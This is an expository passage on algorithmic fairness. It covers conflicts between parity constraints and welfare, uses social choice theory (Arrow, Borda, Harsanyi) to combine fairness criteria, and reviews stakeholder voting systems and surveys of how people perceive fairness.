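Hu and Chen's proof concerns support vector machines, which separate approvals from refusals with a boundary chosen to leave a wide margin between them. They limit how strongly group membership is related to distance from the boundary, a common substitute for limiting the gap in decisions directly. Tightening this limit moves the boundary. A small move may not cross anyone, so the classifier fits the data worse while every decision stays the same. If the boundary does cross someone, that person may lose an approval without anyone else gaining one.

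On the Adult income data, with men and women as the groups, approvals rose and fell as Hu and Chen tightened the limit, and some stricter classifiers were worse for both groups than looser ones. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Part of the problem also comes from the substitute constraint, since a lender that sets separate cut-offs to equalize selection rates, as in the table above, does not reduce approvals in either group.

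Any set of decisions also implies a view about whose welfare matters. Hu and Chen prove that for every classifier there are weights on individuals under which a planner maximizing the weighted sum of utilities would choose the same decisions. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) derives the weights implied by a limit on the gap in selection rates. These weights are positive for members of the disadvantaged group and negative for members of the advantaged one. In the loan example, a lender that pays a penalty of 0.2 per percentage point acts as if each loan in B benefited society by 0.2 and each loan in A harmed it by 0.2, whether or not the borrower repays. Few people would defend those values if a regulator stated them openly, which is a reason to choose weights directly.

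### Populations on which parity and welfare disagree

Liang and Lu prove that these conflicts are more general than badly chosen constraints or unusual welfare functions could explain. In their example, a hospital must decide whom to treat and knows only which of two equally large groups each patient belongs to. Ninety percent of patients in group 1 need treatment, compared with 10 percent in group 0. A patient has well-being 1 after the right decision and 0 after the wrong one.

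A designer who maximizes welfare treats everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, which gives both groups an average of 0.9. Equalized odds rules this out. The hospital cannot distinguish patients within a group, so it can equalize the error rates only by treating the same share q of each:

| Share treated | Average in group 1 | Average in group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% in group 1, 0% in group 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
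| 100% in both | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% in both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0% in both | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Under equalized odds, the two averages add up to 1 for any q, so the worse-off group's average can be at most 0.5. A designer who cares about that group therefore also objects to the constraint. Loosening the constraint does not help unless it allows the largest possible gap, because the welfare designer's treatment rates differ by 100 percentage points.

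Liang and Lu's proposition extends this to a class of designers. It pairs any designer who maximizes some measure of accuracy subject to equalized odds, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates or equal selection rates with any designer who maximizes a welfare function of the kind described above. For every such pair, there is a population for which the two choose differently. The proof constructs a population like the hospital's, where group membership is the only information and predicts need almost perfectly. The welfare designer then treats the groups in opposite ways, while each of the four constraints requires treating them alike. The only condition on the utilities is that different people need different decisions.

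The proposition does not show that the two designers often disagree. For example, if 90 percent of both groups needed treatment, treating everyone would maximize welfare and satisfy equalized odds. The proposition also does not cover sufficiency or estimate how much welfare is lost in a typical hospital or bank. Liang and Lu write that their result does not make parity constraints misguided. It means that anyone who wants these constraints to hold for all populations needs a justification other than the veil of ignorance.

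### Welfare as the objective, and the objections

Some researchers conclude that designers should maximize welfare directly. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued in 2018 that formal fairness criteria may "harm the very groups they are meant to protect" (reported in Das, 2022, *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*). In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue more broadly that a fairness constraint can make benefits equal but not large, whereas a welfare function covers both aims. The function's weights also make the value judgments visible and open to dispute.

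Rosenfeld and Xu add that maximizing accuracy also involves a value judgment, since it amounts to maximizing a welfare function in which everyone benefits equally from a correct prediction. They give the example of a school that uses a model to choose students for help with a final exam. The model predicts which students the help will work for, but not how much each student would gain from passing or whether those chosen will take part.

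The most practical objection is that well-being is hard to measure. A regulator who does not know whether default harms a borrower more than two thirds as much as repayment helps cannot tell whether the 30 extra loans help B. Asking applicants how much they need a loan would not settle the question, because they have a reason to exaggerate. Institutions often use proxies instead. Das mentions quality-adjusted life years in medicine and a vulnerability score in services for homeless people, though the score's validity is in doubt. He suggests that predictions of concrete outcomes, such as whether a household will stay housed, may come closer to what matters.

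But this difficulty doesn't justify falling back on parity. A regulator who requires equal selection rates without knowing the cost of default still affects borrowers' welfare, and doesn't know whether the requirement helps or harms them.

Another objection is that someone must decide whose welfare counts. If default costs 0.5, equal selection rates raise borrowers' total from 49 to 52 and cut profit from 42 to 36. A planner who weighs borrowers' welfare and the lender's profit equally would keep the original rule, because the combined total falls from 91 to 88. A planner who values borrowers' gains more than twice as highly as profit would choose equal selection rates. Das recalls a 1960s Seattle committee that decided who would receive kidney dialysis, relying heavily on judgments of social worth that reflected its members' own values. Rosenfeld and Xu list their approach's dependence on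 a central planner among its limitations.

Das also points out that many institutions do not maximize any standard welfare function. Suppose there is one place in a program and three people who would benefit:

| Person | Well-being without the place | Well-being with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |

Homelessness services often choose the person in greatest need (person 1). A selective school may choose whoever will end up best off (person 3). Emergency triage chooses the person who gains most (person 2), which is the only one of these principles that matches utilitarianism when there is a single place. Organ transplant programs commonly put the sickest patients first, even when treating healthier ones earlier might save more life overall. Das explains that people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them. A welfare function could count that feeling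 as a harm, but the harm would be hard to estimate.

Parity may also matter for a reason unrelated to benefits. Most people would defend giving every citizen one vote without calculating who gains from it, because equal votes express equal standing. Equal selection rates could similarly signal that an institution regards both groups as full members of the community. Hu and Chen also accept that utilitarian sums leave out some reasons to limit inequality. The argument from equal standing is more persuasive for places on a jury or at a university than for loans that most of the extra borrowers will fail to repay, because a group gains little respect from a policy that leaves its members in debt.

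### Inequality within groups and the power to choose

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that the leading fairness criteria legitimize inequality between people of different "merit", cover only how the algorithm itself treats people, and leave out inequality within groups.

The loan example illustrates all three. The lender's measure of merit is the chance of repaying, so its criteria for equal treatment let it refuse 80 people in B who may be poor through no fault of their own. *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy 2023) adds that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, since they treat any departure from profit maximization as bias. By that standard, a lender that accepted a small loss to lend more to B would be biased against A.

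Equal selection rates leave most of the inequality within group B in place. If a default reduces welfare by 0.5, the 20 strong applicants receive 14 of the group's 17 units of welfare, 30 weak applicants share the other 3, and 50 people get nothing. A welfare function reflects this inequality only if it is applied to individuals rather than to group averages.

Kasy and Abebe propose studying an algorithm's causal effect on inequality instead, which requires a comparison with what would happen without it. A lender with no scores would approve everyone in the loan example, since the average loan is profitable. Introducing the scores then changes the groups' welfare as follows:

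| | Everyone approved | Scores and a 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Default costs 0.5: A and B | 40 and 22 | 35 and 14 |
| Gap | 18 | 21 |
| Default costs 2: A and B | −20 and −56 | 20 and 8 |
| Gap | 36 | 12 |

The same calibrated scores widen the gap between the groups if the cost of default is low and narrow it if the cost is high. An auditor who examined only the scores could not detect either effect.

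Kasy and Abebe also propose examining the distribution of power. In their slides, *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making* (Abebe and Kasy, 2021), they ask who chooses an algorithm's objective function. Replacing profit with welfare leaves that question open, because a bank that chose its own welfare weights could choose ones that justify what it already does. Borrowers would have more influence if they, or a legislature accountable to them, helped set the weights.

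## Social choice methods for combining criteria and opinions

If borrowers, bankers and legislators all help set the weights, someone has to combine their views into one decision. *Social choice theory* studies procedures for doing this, including voting rules. A single regulator faces a similar problem when it cares about profit and several fairness criteria, and researchers often model this as an election in which the criteria are the voters.

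The comparison between combining criteria and combining people's opinions has limits. A regulator may decide that profit matters twice as much as equal selection rates, but few people would accept one citizen having twice the vote of another. Citizens can also misreport their views to get their way. Finally, a regulator knows how strongly it cares about each criterion, while comparing the strength of different people's preferences is much harder.

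### Majority voting among criteria

Suppose a regulator must choose among three of the lender's rules: maximum profit (M), equal selection rates (P) and equal opportunity (O).

| Criterion | M | P | O | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 42 | 36 | 34 | M, P, O |
| Gap in selection rates | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | P, O, M |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 | O, P, M |
| Gap in positive predictive values | 0 | 0.24 | 0.27 | M, P, O |

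With only the first three criteria, P beats both M and O by two to one, so P wins. Adding the gap in positive predictive values leaves P and M tied, with two criteria each. If the regulator then adds accuracy, which ranks the rules in the same order as profit here, M beats both P and O by three to two.

The winner therefore depends on who writes the list. Accuracy and profit measure nearly the same thing in this example, so counting both gives one concern two votes. Elections among people guard against this because each person votes once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes in votes. Treating all voters alike is a reasonable requirement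 when the voters are citizens, but there is no reason to apply it to a list of metrics.

Majority voting can also fail to produce a winner. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, although every member has a consistent ranking. Fairness criteria can produce such a cycle too. Compare M with the lender's best equalized-odds rule (E) and with a rule (Q) that makes 32 extra loans in B, two more than equal selection rates require:

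| Criterion | M | Q | E | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 42 | 35.6 | 28 | M, Q, E |
| Gap in selection rates | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Q, E, M |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0 | E, M, Q |

M beats Q, Q beats E and E beats M, each on two of the three criteria. Whichever rule the regulator picks, another does better on most of them.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that other voting rules cannot escape this kind of trouble without giving up something else. With criteria in place of voters, his theorem concerns procedures that turn several rankings into an overall ranking, and it sets five conditions:

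1. *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. *Social ordering*: the result is always a consistent ranking, possibly with ties and never with a cycle.
3. *Weak Pareto*: if one option is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
4. *Nondictatorship*: no single criterion settles every comparison on which it has a strict preference, whatever the others show.
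5. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two options depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.

Arrow's theorem states that with three or more options and at least two criteria, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second, as the cycle shows.

The *Borda count*, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, avoids cycles by giving each option points for its position in each ranking. With three options, first place gets 3 points, second place 2 and last place 1. On the four criteria in the first table, P gets 9 points, M gets 8 and O gets 7. But if the regulator drops O and gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, M and P tie with 6 each. The Borda count therefore fails the fifth condition, because P's lead over M depended on O, a rule that nobody was going to choose.

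Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measure how large such failures are in practice. They remove each candidate in turn and count how many pairs of the remaining candidates change order. They also measure how far a result departs from majority preferences. Across 1,070 Scottish local elections, the Borda count scored best on both measures among the five voting rules they compared. This supports using it in elections, but the result may not carry over to combining a handful of criteria, which can disagree in ways that a whole electorate rarely does.

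Some philosophers doubt that the theorem applies to criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes Susan Hurley's argument from the 1980s that a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way, whereas a person can change their mind. For these 200 applicants, for example, profit can only rank M above P above O. A procedure for this one choice therefore need not handle every combination of rankings, which removes the reason for the first condition.

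Other versions of the theorem require only one combination of rankings, and Michael Morreau has argued that they might sometimes apply to criteria. They replace independence with *neutrality*: if the criteria that favor x over y are the same ones that favor z over w, the procedure must treat both pairs alike. The loan example shows why a regulator should reject this condition. Making 10 extra loans in B reduces profit by 2 and narrows the selection gap, while making 30 reduces profit by 6 and closes the gap. Compared with making no extra loans, both options are worse on profit and better on the selection gap. Neutrality ignores the size of these gains and losses, which the regulator needs to know to make a trade-off. It therefore forbids the regulator to approve of 10 extra loans and object to 30, although the regulator could have good reason to do so.

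### When the rankings have a common shape

One way around Arrow's theorem is to drop the first condition and rely on patterns in the rankings. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the options can be lined up so that each ranking has one best option and the others get worse the further they are from it on either side. The rankings here are single-peaked when the rules are ordered by the number of extra loans they make in B, which is 0 for M, 30 for P and 40 for O. Profit is highest at 0 and falls steadily, the selection gap is smallest at 30 and grows in both directions, and the gap in true positive rates is smallest at 40.

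Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never cycles if the rankings are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd. The winner is the median of the voters' best points. The first three criteria have their best points at 0, 30 and 40 extra loans, so P, with 30, wins even if the regulator may choose any number in between.

Adding the gap in positive predictive values breaks Black's second requirement. The best points are now 0, 0, 30 and 40. M ties with both P and O, yet P beats O by three to one, so the results do not form a consistent ranking. A standard fix is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking. If the phantom's best point is 10 extra loans, the median becomes 10. This restores consistency only by having the regulator make the hard choice, since it can get any result from 0 to 30 by choosing the phantom.

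Rankings of three options without ties are single-peaked exactly when at least one option never comes last. The rankings in the first table are single-peaked because P never comes last. Those in the second are not, because M, Q and E each come last once. E does not fit on the line of extra loans because it also means refusing strong applicants in A.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such patterns in language model evaluations, treating the models as options and the metrics as voters. Its main data come from HELM MMLU, which compares 23 older models, including GPT-4, on exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and output length.

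They searched many sets of three metrics and found at least one cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. The metrics in those cycles all measured accuracy or efficiency rather than fairness, so the finding does not establish how often fairness criteria cycle.

Cycles look much rarer when every combination counts equally. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 settings, each combining three to five models with three to six metrics. In 1,426 settings (40.9 percent), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Across all pairs of a setting and a subject, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.65 percent of the time, compared with 66.64 percent for random rankings.

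Agreement among the metrics explains much of this. With three metrics in each set, the results were as follows:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The four accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one. Independence, separation and sufficiency differ from one another far more, so a regulator comparing them should not expect figures as high as those in the top row.

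Gordienko and colleagues also found that the Borda count can be unstable in practice. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others. They recommend first testing whether the rankings are single-peaked or fit one of two other patterns that also prevent cycles. If none holds, the evaluator should check the majority comparisons directly. If these cycle, the evaluator should look for an option that beats every other, and failing that, for the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. This group is often smaller than the full list, but in the cycle of M, Q and E it contains all three rules.

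### Criteria on a common scale

Another way out is to use more information than rankings contain. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough unless those strengths can also be compared between people. Criteria must be comparable too. If P lowers profit by 6 and narrows the selection gap by 30 percentage points, judging whether the trade-off is worthwhile requires deciding how much profit a percentage point is worth.

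Arrow thought that comparing different people's utilities was meaningless. A regulator comparing its own criteria has an easier task, because it can decide how much weight to give each one. P is better than M if the regulator values each percentage point at more than the 0.2 it costs in profit. People may still disagree about what a point is worth, but they can argue openly about this difference in values.

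Grades require less precision. Suppose the regulator calls a profit of at least 35 good and one of at least 30 fair, and calls a gap of at most 5 points good and one of at most 15 fair. Anything worse is poor. Using the first three criteria, it then ranks the rules by their median grade:

| Rule | Profit | Selection gap | True positive gap | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
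| P | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| O | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |

Removing O would not affect the grades of M or P, so the method satisfies a version of Arrow's independence condition. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a more refined version of the method, called majority judgment, for elections. The method works only if the grades have a shared meaning. For criteria, the regulator supplies that meaning by setting the thresholds, which affect the result. For example, P and O would tie if a good profit started at 40.

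### Harsanyi's theorem and the case for a weighted sum

Once criteria are on a common scale, the evaluator still needs a formula to combine them. The economist John Harsanyi, whose veil-of-ignorance argument appeared in the previous section, proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both judge risky prospects by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

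*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (Kinney, 2025) applies Harsanyi's theorem to one evaluator with several criteria. Kinney imagines an agent for each measure of accuracy or fairness who cares only about that measure. He assumes that if all these agents are indifferent between two lotteries, the evaluator should be too. By the theorem, the overall value of an algorithm is then a weighted sum of the agents' utilities.

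The loan example shows how the premise leads to a sum. Suppose the regulator cares about profit and the selection gap, each in direct proportion to its size:

1. Making 15 extra loans in B gives a profit of 39 and a gap of 15 points.
2. A coin flip between M and P gives the same profit and the same gap on average.
3. The agent for profit and the agent for equal selection are both indifferent between the two, so by the premise the regulator is as well.
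4. The value of the coin flip is the average of the values of M and P, so 15 extra loans must be worth exactly halfway between them.

The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, which leaves no room for any formula but a weighted sum.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have objected to such premises when real people are involved, arguing that what matters is how people fare once the uncertainty is over. A lottery may look acceptable to everyone in advance and still be certain to leave someone very badly off. Kinney grants that this objection has force for people's well-being, but replies that his agents are hypothetical, so nobody is wronged if one of them does badly. This reply is only partly convincing, since fairness measures matter because of the people they describe. If the coin lands on M, members of B face a gap of 30 points, and it may be little comfort to them that a different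 result was equally likely.

Even if one grants the premise, it establishes less than it seems to, because it allows any real number as a weight, including negative ones. An evaluator who preferred larger gaps between groups, other things being equal, would satisfy it.

The utilities also need not be proportional to the measures. Suppose the regulator subtracts 0.01 times the square of the selection gap from profit:

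| Extra loans in B | Profit | Gap in points | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 30 | 33 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 36 |
| 20 | 38 | 10 | 37 |
| 30 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The best choice is now 20 extra loans. An earlier section explained that a penalty proportional to the gap cannot single out a rule in the middle of this frontier, but a curved penalty easily can. Both kinds of penalty are consistent with Kinney's theorem. He also allows utilities that depend on several measures at once, for an evaluator who cares about a fairness gap mainly when accuracy is high. If these functions are unrestricted, almost any ranking of algorithms can be written as a weighted sum, if necessary with a single term. The theorem then leaves the substantive questions to whoever picks the functions. Kinney largely accepts this, and writes that the weights and the shapes of the utilities are proper subjects for moral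 and political debate.

Kinney considers replacing his premise with weak Pareto, which applies only when one lottery is better than another on every measure. He reports that John Weymark showed in 1993 that weak Pareto does not guarantee a weighted sum. But it can fail to produce one only if no lottery is better than another on every measure. Kinney's measures can all improve together, so weak Pareto is enough to guarantee a weighted sum in his case.

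To see why, suppose two lotteries are equal on every measure, but the evaluator prefers the first. Mix into the second a small chance of a result that is good on every measure, and into the first the same chance of a result that is worse on every measure. The second lottery is now better on every measure, so weak Pareto requires the evaluator to prefer it. But if the chance is small enough, the evaluator will still prefer the first. This contradiction means the evaluator must be indifferent between lotteries that are equal on every measure, which is Kinney's premise. Weak Pareto also rules out negative weights, so assuming it would have given Kinney a stronger conclusion.

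### An application to COMPAS

Kinney illustrates the method with 7,212 of the defendants in ProPublica's data. He treats each COMPAS score as a probability, so that a 7 means a 70 percent chance of reoffending, and calculates two measures of accuracy and one of fairness, equal opportunity. He counts not reoffending as the positive outcome, so a false negative is a person who was predicted to reoffend but did not. ProPublica called this a false positive. Kinney finds a false negative rate of nearly 44 percent for black defendants and 29 percent for others. He averages predicted probabilities instead of applying a cut-off, so his measure is closer to the balance conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues than to an error rate.

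All three measures are negative, with zero as the ideal. Kinney first defines the utility of a measure as 1 divided by its distance from zero:

| Measure | Value | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (Brier score) | −0.459 | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.740 | 1.35 |
| Equal opportunity | −0.145 | 6.90 |

With positive weights that add up to 1, COMPAS gets its highest value when nearly all the weight is on equal opportunity. This is odd, because COMPAS is famous for violating equal opportunity. Kinney suggests that one could either accept the result and conclude that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair, or change the utility. Taking the natural logarithm of the fairness utility lowers it to 1.93, and COMPAS then looks best to someone who cares only about squared error.

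We learn little about COMPAS from either verdict. The utility of 6.90 for fairness exceeds the 2.18 for accuracy only because of the units, since the two aren't on the same scale. Kinney warns that a single overall value means little and that the method is for comparing algorithms. His formulas are risky even for comparisons, because both give infinite value to a gap of exactly zero. A lender that refused everyone would have no gap in true positive rates, so it would beat any useful rule as long as equal opportunity had some weight. Kinney assumes for simplicity that no measure reaches zero.

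### Stakeholders' models and food donations

The methods covered so far are designed for one evaluator. When several people have a say, they may disagree about the weights, and each has a claim to influence the result. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a system for this situation with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food to organizations such as food pantries. Sending food where it is needed most can mean long drives, so the nonprofit had to balance equity against efficiency.

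The system works in four steps:

1. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff each build a model of their own priorities.
2. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the organizations that could receive it.
3. The Borda count combines the rankings.
4. The system explains its recommendations to the staff, who make the decision.

Modeling people's choices lets them take part in thousands of decisions without voting on each one, but it depends on the models being accurate. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which describes an early stage of the project, reports that the voters were a few dozen stakeholders, many of whom compared as many as 100 pairs of options. The resulting models predicted people's choices between two options with about 90 percent accuracy.

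When Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. The participants trusted it and considered it fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the organization's managers made decisions. The results are encouraging, but a test on past data cannot show how volunteers would respond to the new assignments. People who helped design an algorithm may also judge it more favorably than others would. Lee and colleagues also found that the method for building the models may have influenced the beliefs people expressed.

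The result of such a vote also depends on who takes part. Suppose a donation could go to a nearby pantry with little need, a distant one with great need, or one in between. A volunteer's model ranks them by distance, a recipient's model ranks them by need, and a staff member's model puts the middle one first and the distant one second. With one voter of each kind, the middle pantry wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for the distant one and 5 for the nearby one. With five volunteers instead of one, the nearby pantry wins with 17 points, against 15 for the middle one. No voting rule determines how many volunteers should take part for each recipient.

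*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that AI systems assembled from many contributors' models could use the same design, with each model ranking the options, but does not test the idea.

### Averaging people's weights

A simpler method is to average everyone's weights and use the result for every decision. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, show that this can leave a minority with almost no influence. They consider rules that score each option by a weighted sum of its features, such as travel distance and need. They argue that a group with a given share of the voters should agree with the final ranking on at least that share of pairs of options.

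One can picture each group's weights as an arrow whose direction shows its priorities. Suppose 60 percent of voters have one direction and 40 percent have another, 170 degrees away, so their priorities are almost opposite. The ordinary average leaves the result only 19 degrees from the majority. If the options are spread evenly in all directions, two rules agree on a share of pairs equal to 1 minus the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Agreement therefore works out as follows:

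| Method | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | 16% |
| Angular mean | 62% | 43% |

The *angular mean* instead averages the angles, by minimizing the weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' directions. Here it lies 68 degrees from the majority. Baharav and colleagues prove that it gives every group at least its proportional share in the long run. The proof assumes that the options' features are spread evenly in all directions, which may not be true of real applicants or organizations. No fixed set of weights can guarantee proportional shares within every batch of options, but the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches grow.

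The researchers tested five methods, including the Borda count, on three sets of real preferences, one of them from the food donation project. Voters in each set mostly agreed, and every method easily gave all of them their share. The angular mean did clearly better than the ordinary average only after the researchers selected voters who disagreed more. The choice of voting rule therefore probably mattered much less to 412 Food Rescue than getting people's models right. The choice would matter more in a dispute over bail or lending if people's priorities were sharply opposed.

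### Fairness agents in recommender systems

In SCRUF-D, an online recommendation system, the voters are again criteria. A software agent for each fairness concern votes on what to recommend, and an ordinary recommendation algorithm votes on behalf of the user's tastes. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (Aird, All and colleagues, 2023) tests the system on data from Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. One agent promotes large loans, and another promotes loans to borrowers in countries that attract few lenders.

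When a user arrives, the system first decides which agents take part. It can pick the one with the worst recent fairness record, or weigh that record against the user's interests. In the lottery version, an agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its unfairness multiplied by the square of its compatibility with the user. Suppose one agent has an unfairness of 0.5 and a compatibility of 0.4, and another has 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.08 and 0.128, so the second agent is chosen 62 percent of the time, although its concern is less urgent. The system thus tends to promote loans from neglected countries to users who are likely to fund them.

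A voting rule then combines the agents' rankings with the recommender's. Aird and colleagues compared the Borda count with two rules based on pairwise majorities and with *rescoring*, which adds a bonus to the predicted rating of each item an agent promotes. On the Kiva data, rescoring preserved the most accuracy and the pairwise rules generally gave the most fairness. However, the pairwise rules had little effect when all the agents took part with small weights. For example, if the recommender has 60 percent of the weight and two agents have 20 percent each, the recommender's ranking decides every pairwise comparison, whereas under rescoring each agent's bonus still adds to an item's score.

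*Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, 2024) gives three agents different definitions of fairness. On the Kiva data, these were a loan above $5,000 near the top of users' lists, comparable exposure for loans from poorly funded countries, and a fifth of recommendations from poorly funded sectors. Rescoring did best on both the Kiva data and a set of movie ratings. On Kiva, it raised a combined fairness score above 0.9 out of 1 with no noticeable loss of accuracy.

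Rescoring is a weighted sum, and its success fits Sen's point about comparable information. If a user's predicted ratings for two loans are 4.5 and 4.4, a bonus of 0.5 for the second loan moves it above the first, but it would not if the ratings were 4.5 and 3.5. A rule that uses only rankings cannot distinguish the two cases. The comparison somewhat favored rescoring, because the size of the bonus came from earlier work that had found that it gave a good trade-off. The 2024 tests also did not include a rival fairness method.

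SCRUF-D makes it easy to add or change a fairness definition without retraining the recommender, but someone has to set each agent's target and the recommender's weight. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) did not test SCRUF-D, partly because its agents and voting rule would have had to be designed and calibrated separately for each of four datasets. Aird and colleagues chose the targets in their own tests, and acknowledged in 2024 that they had not yet consulted stakeholders as fully as choosing suitable metrics would require.

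## Surveys of what people prefer when criteria conflict

Researchers have used online experiments, opinion surveys and interviews to find out people's priorities, which must be known before voting rules or averages can combine them. The answers depend heavily on the question. In one study most people's choices were consistent with equal selection rates, while in another most people accepted a biased algorithm for the sake of accuracy.

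### Matching choices to a criterion

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the fairness criterion that best fits people's idea of discrimination. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for each of two scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. Each question showed the race, gender and true outcome of ten invented people, along with two equally accurate algorithms' predictions for them. Participants said which algorithm they thought was more discriminatory.

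The researchers assumed that people who hold a criterion usually, but not always, pick the algorithm that violates it more. Each of four criteria started with a probability of 25 percent, and each answer raised the probability of the criteria that fit it. A program then picked the next question to best distinguish the criteria. In simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way were enough, compared with at least 600 chosen at random.

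| Best-fitting criterion | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates of positive predictions (demographic parity) | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

Srivastava and her colleagues had expected most people to favor equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Some participants may have chosen demographic parity because it was easy to judge, since it is the only one of the four metrics that doesn't require looking at the true outcomes. To check, the researchers ran a small version of the study that calculated every metric for the participants. Demographic parity still fit the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The questions also didn't test whether people would give up accuracy for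 parity, because the two algorithms were always equally accurate.

*An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) asked each of 502 Mechanical Turk workers to choose between two flawed models for granting bail. In one pairing, the first model mistakenly denied bail to 35 percent of both black and white defendants but was more accurate for one group (79 against 53 percent). The second was 61 percent accurate for both groups but mistakenly denied bail to 45 percent of one and 24 percent of the other. The study paired four properties in this way: accuracy, false positive rates, the share granted bail, and whether the model used race. Each of the six pairings had two versions, one that disadvantaged white defendants and one that disadvantaged black defendants, with about 40 participants per version.

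Only three of the twelve versions produced a statistically significant preference:

| Equal false positive rates against | Group at a disadvantage | Preferred equal false positive rates | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | White | 54% | 15% |
| Equal accuracy | Black | 57% | 18% |
| Equal shares granted bail | White | 47% | 16% |

In each of the other nine, at least 24 percent of participants favored each side.

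The last row conflicts with Srivastava and colleagues' result, since granting bail to equal shares of each group is demographic parity. Harrison and colleagues suggest that how the models were displayed may explain the difference. They used bar charts of percentages and described a false positive as a defendant "mistakenly denied bail", which makes the harm obvious, while Srivastava and colleagues showed ten individuals and left participants to find the pattern. The two studies also asked different questions, and people can answer a question about discrimination differently from one about which model to use. Harrison and colleagues found that 39 percent of participants rated at least one model as having little or no bias but also as not very fair. One participant said that mistakenly denying bail to 35 percent of each group was unbiased but still a high error rate.

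### Dividing a loan

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked about individuals instead of groups. Two applicants each want $50,000, and a loan officer has only $50,000 to give. Participants rated three ways of dividing it from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair). If the applicants' repayment rates are 70 and 40 percent, and each dollar is repaid at its borrower's rate, the options are these:

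| Division | First applicant | Second applicant | Expected repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the better applicant | $50,000 | $0 | $35,000 |
| In proportion to repayment rates | $31,818 | $18,182 | $29,545 |
| Equal | $25,000 | $25,000 | $27,500 |

In a survey, 200 Mechanical Turk workers rated the proportional division higher than the equal one at all four pairs of repayment rates tested. They also rated it higher than giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate when the rates were 55 and 50 percent or 70 and 40 percent, but not clearly higher when the rates were further apart. Saxena and colleagues call the proportional division "calibrated fairness", which has little to do with calibration within groups. Little can be inferred from their result about most lending decisions, where a bank approves or refuses each applicant and cannot compensate one with part of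 another's loan.

A second experiment, with 1,800 people, added the applicants' race. The proportional division remained the most popular overall. When one applicant was far more likely to repay, participants rated it fairer to give that applicant all the money than to split it equally, but only if the applicant was black. Saxena and colleagues read this as some support for affirmative action.

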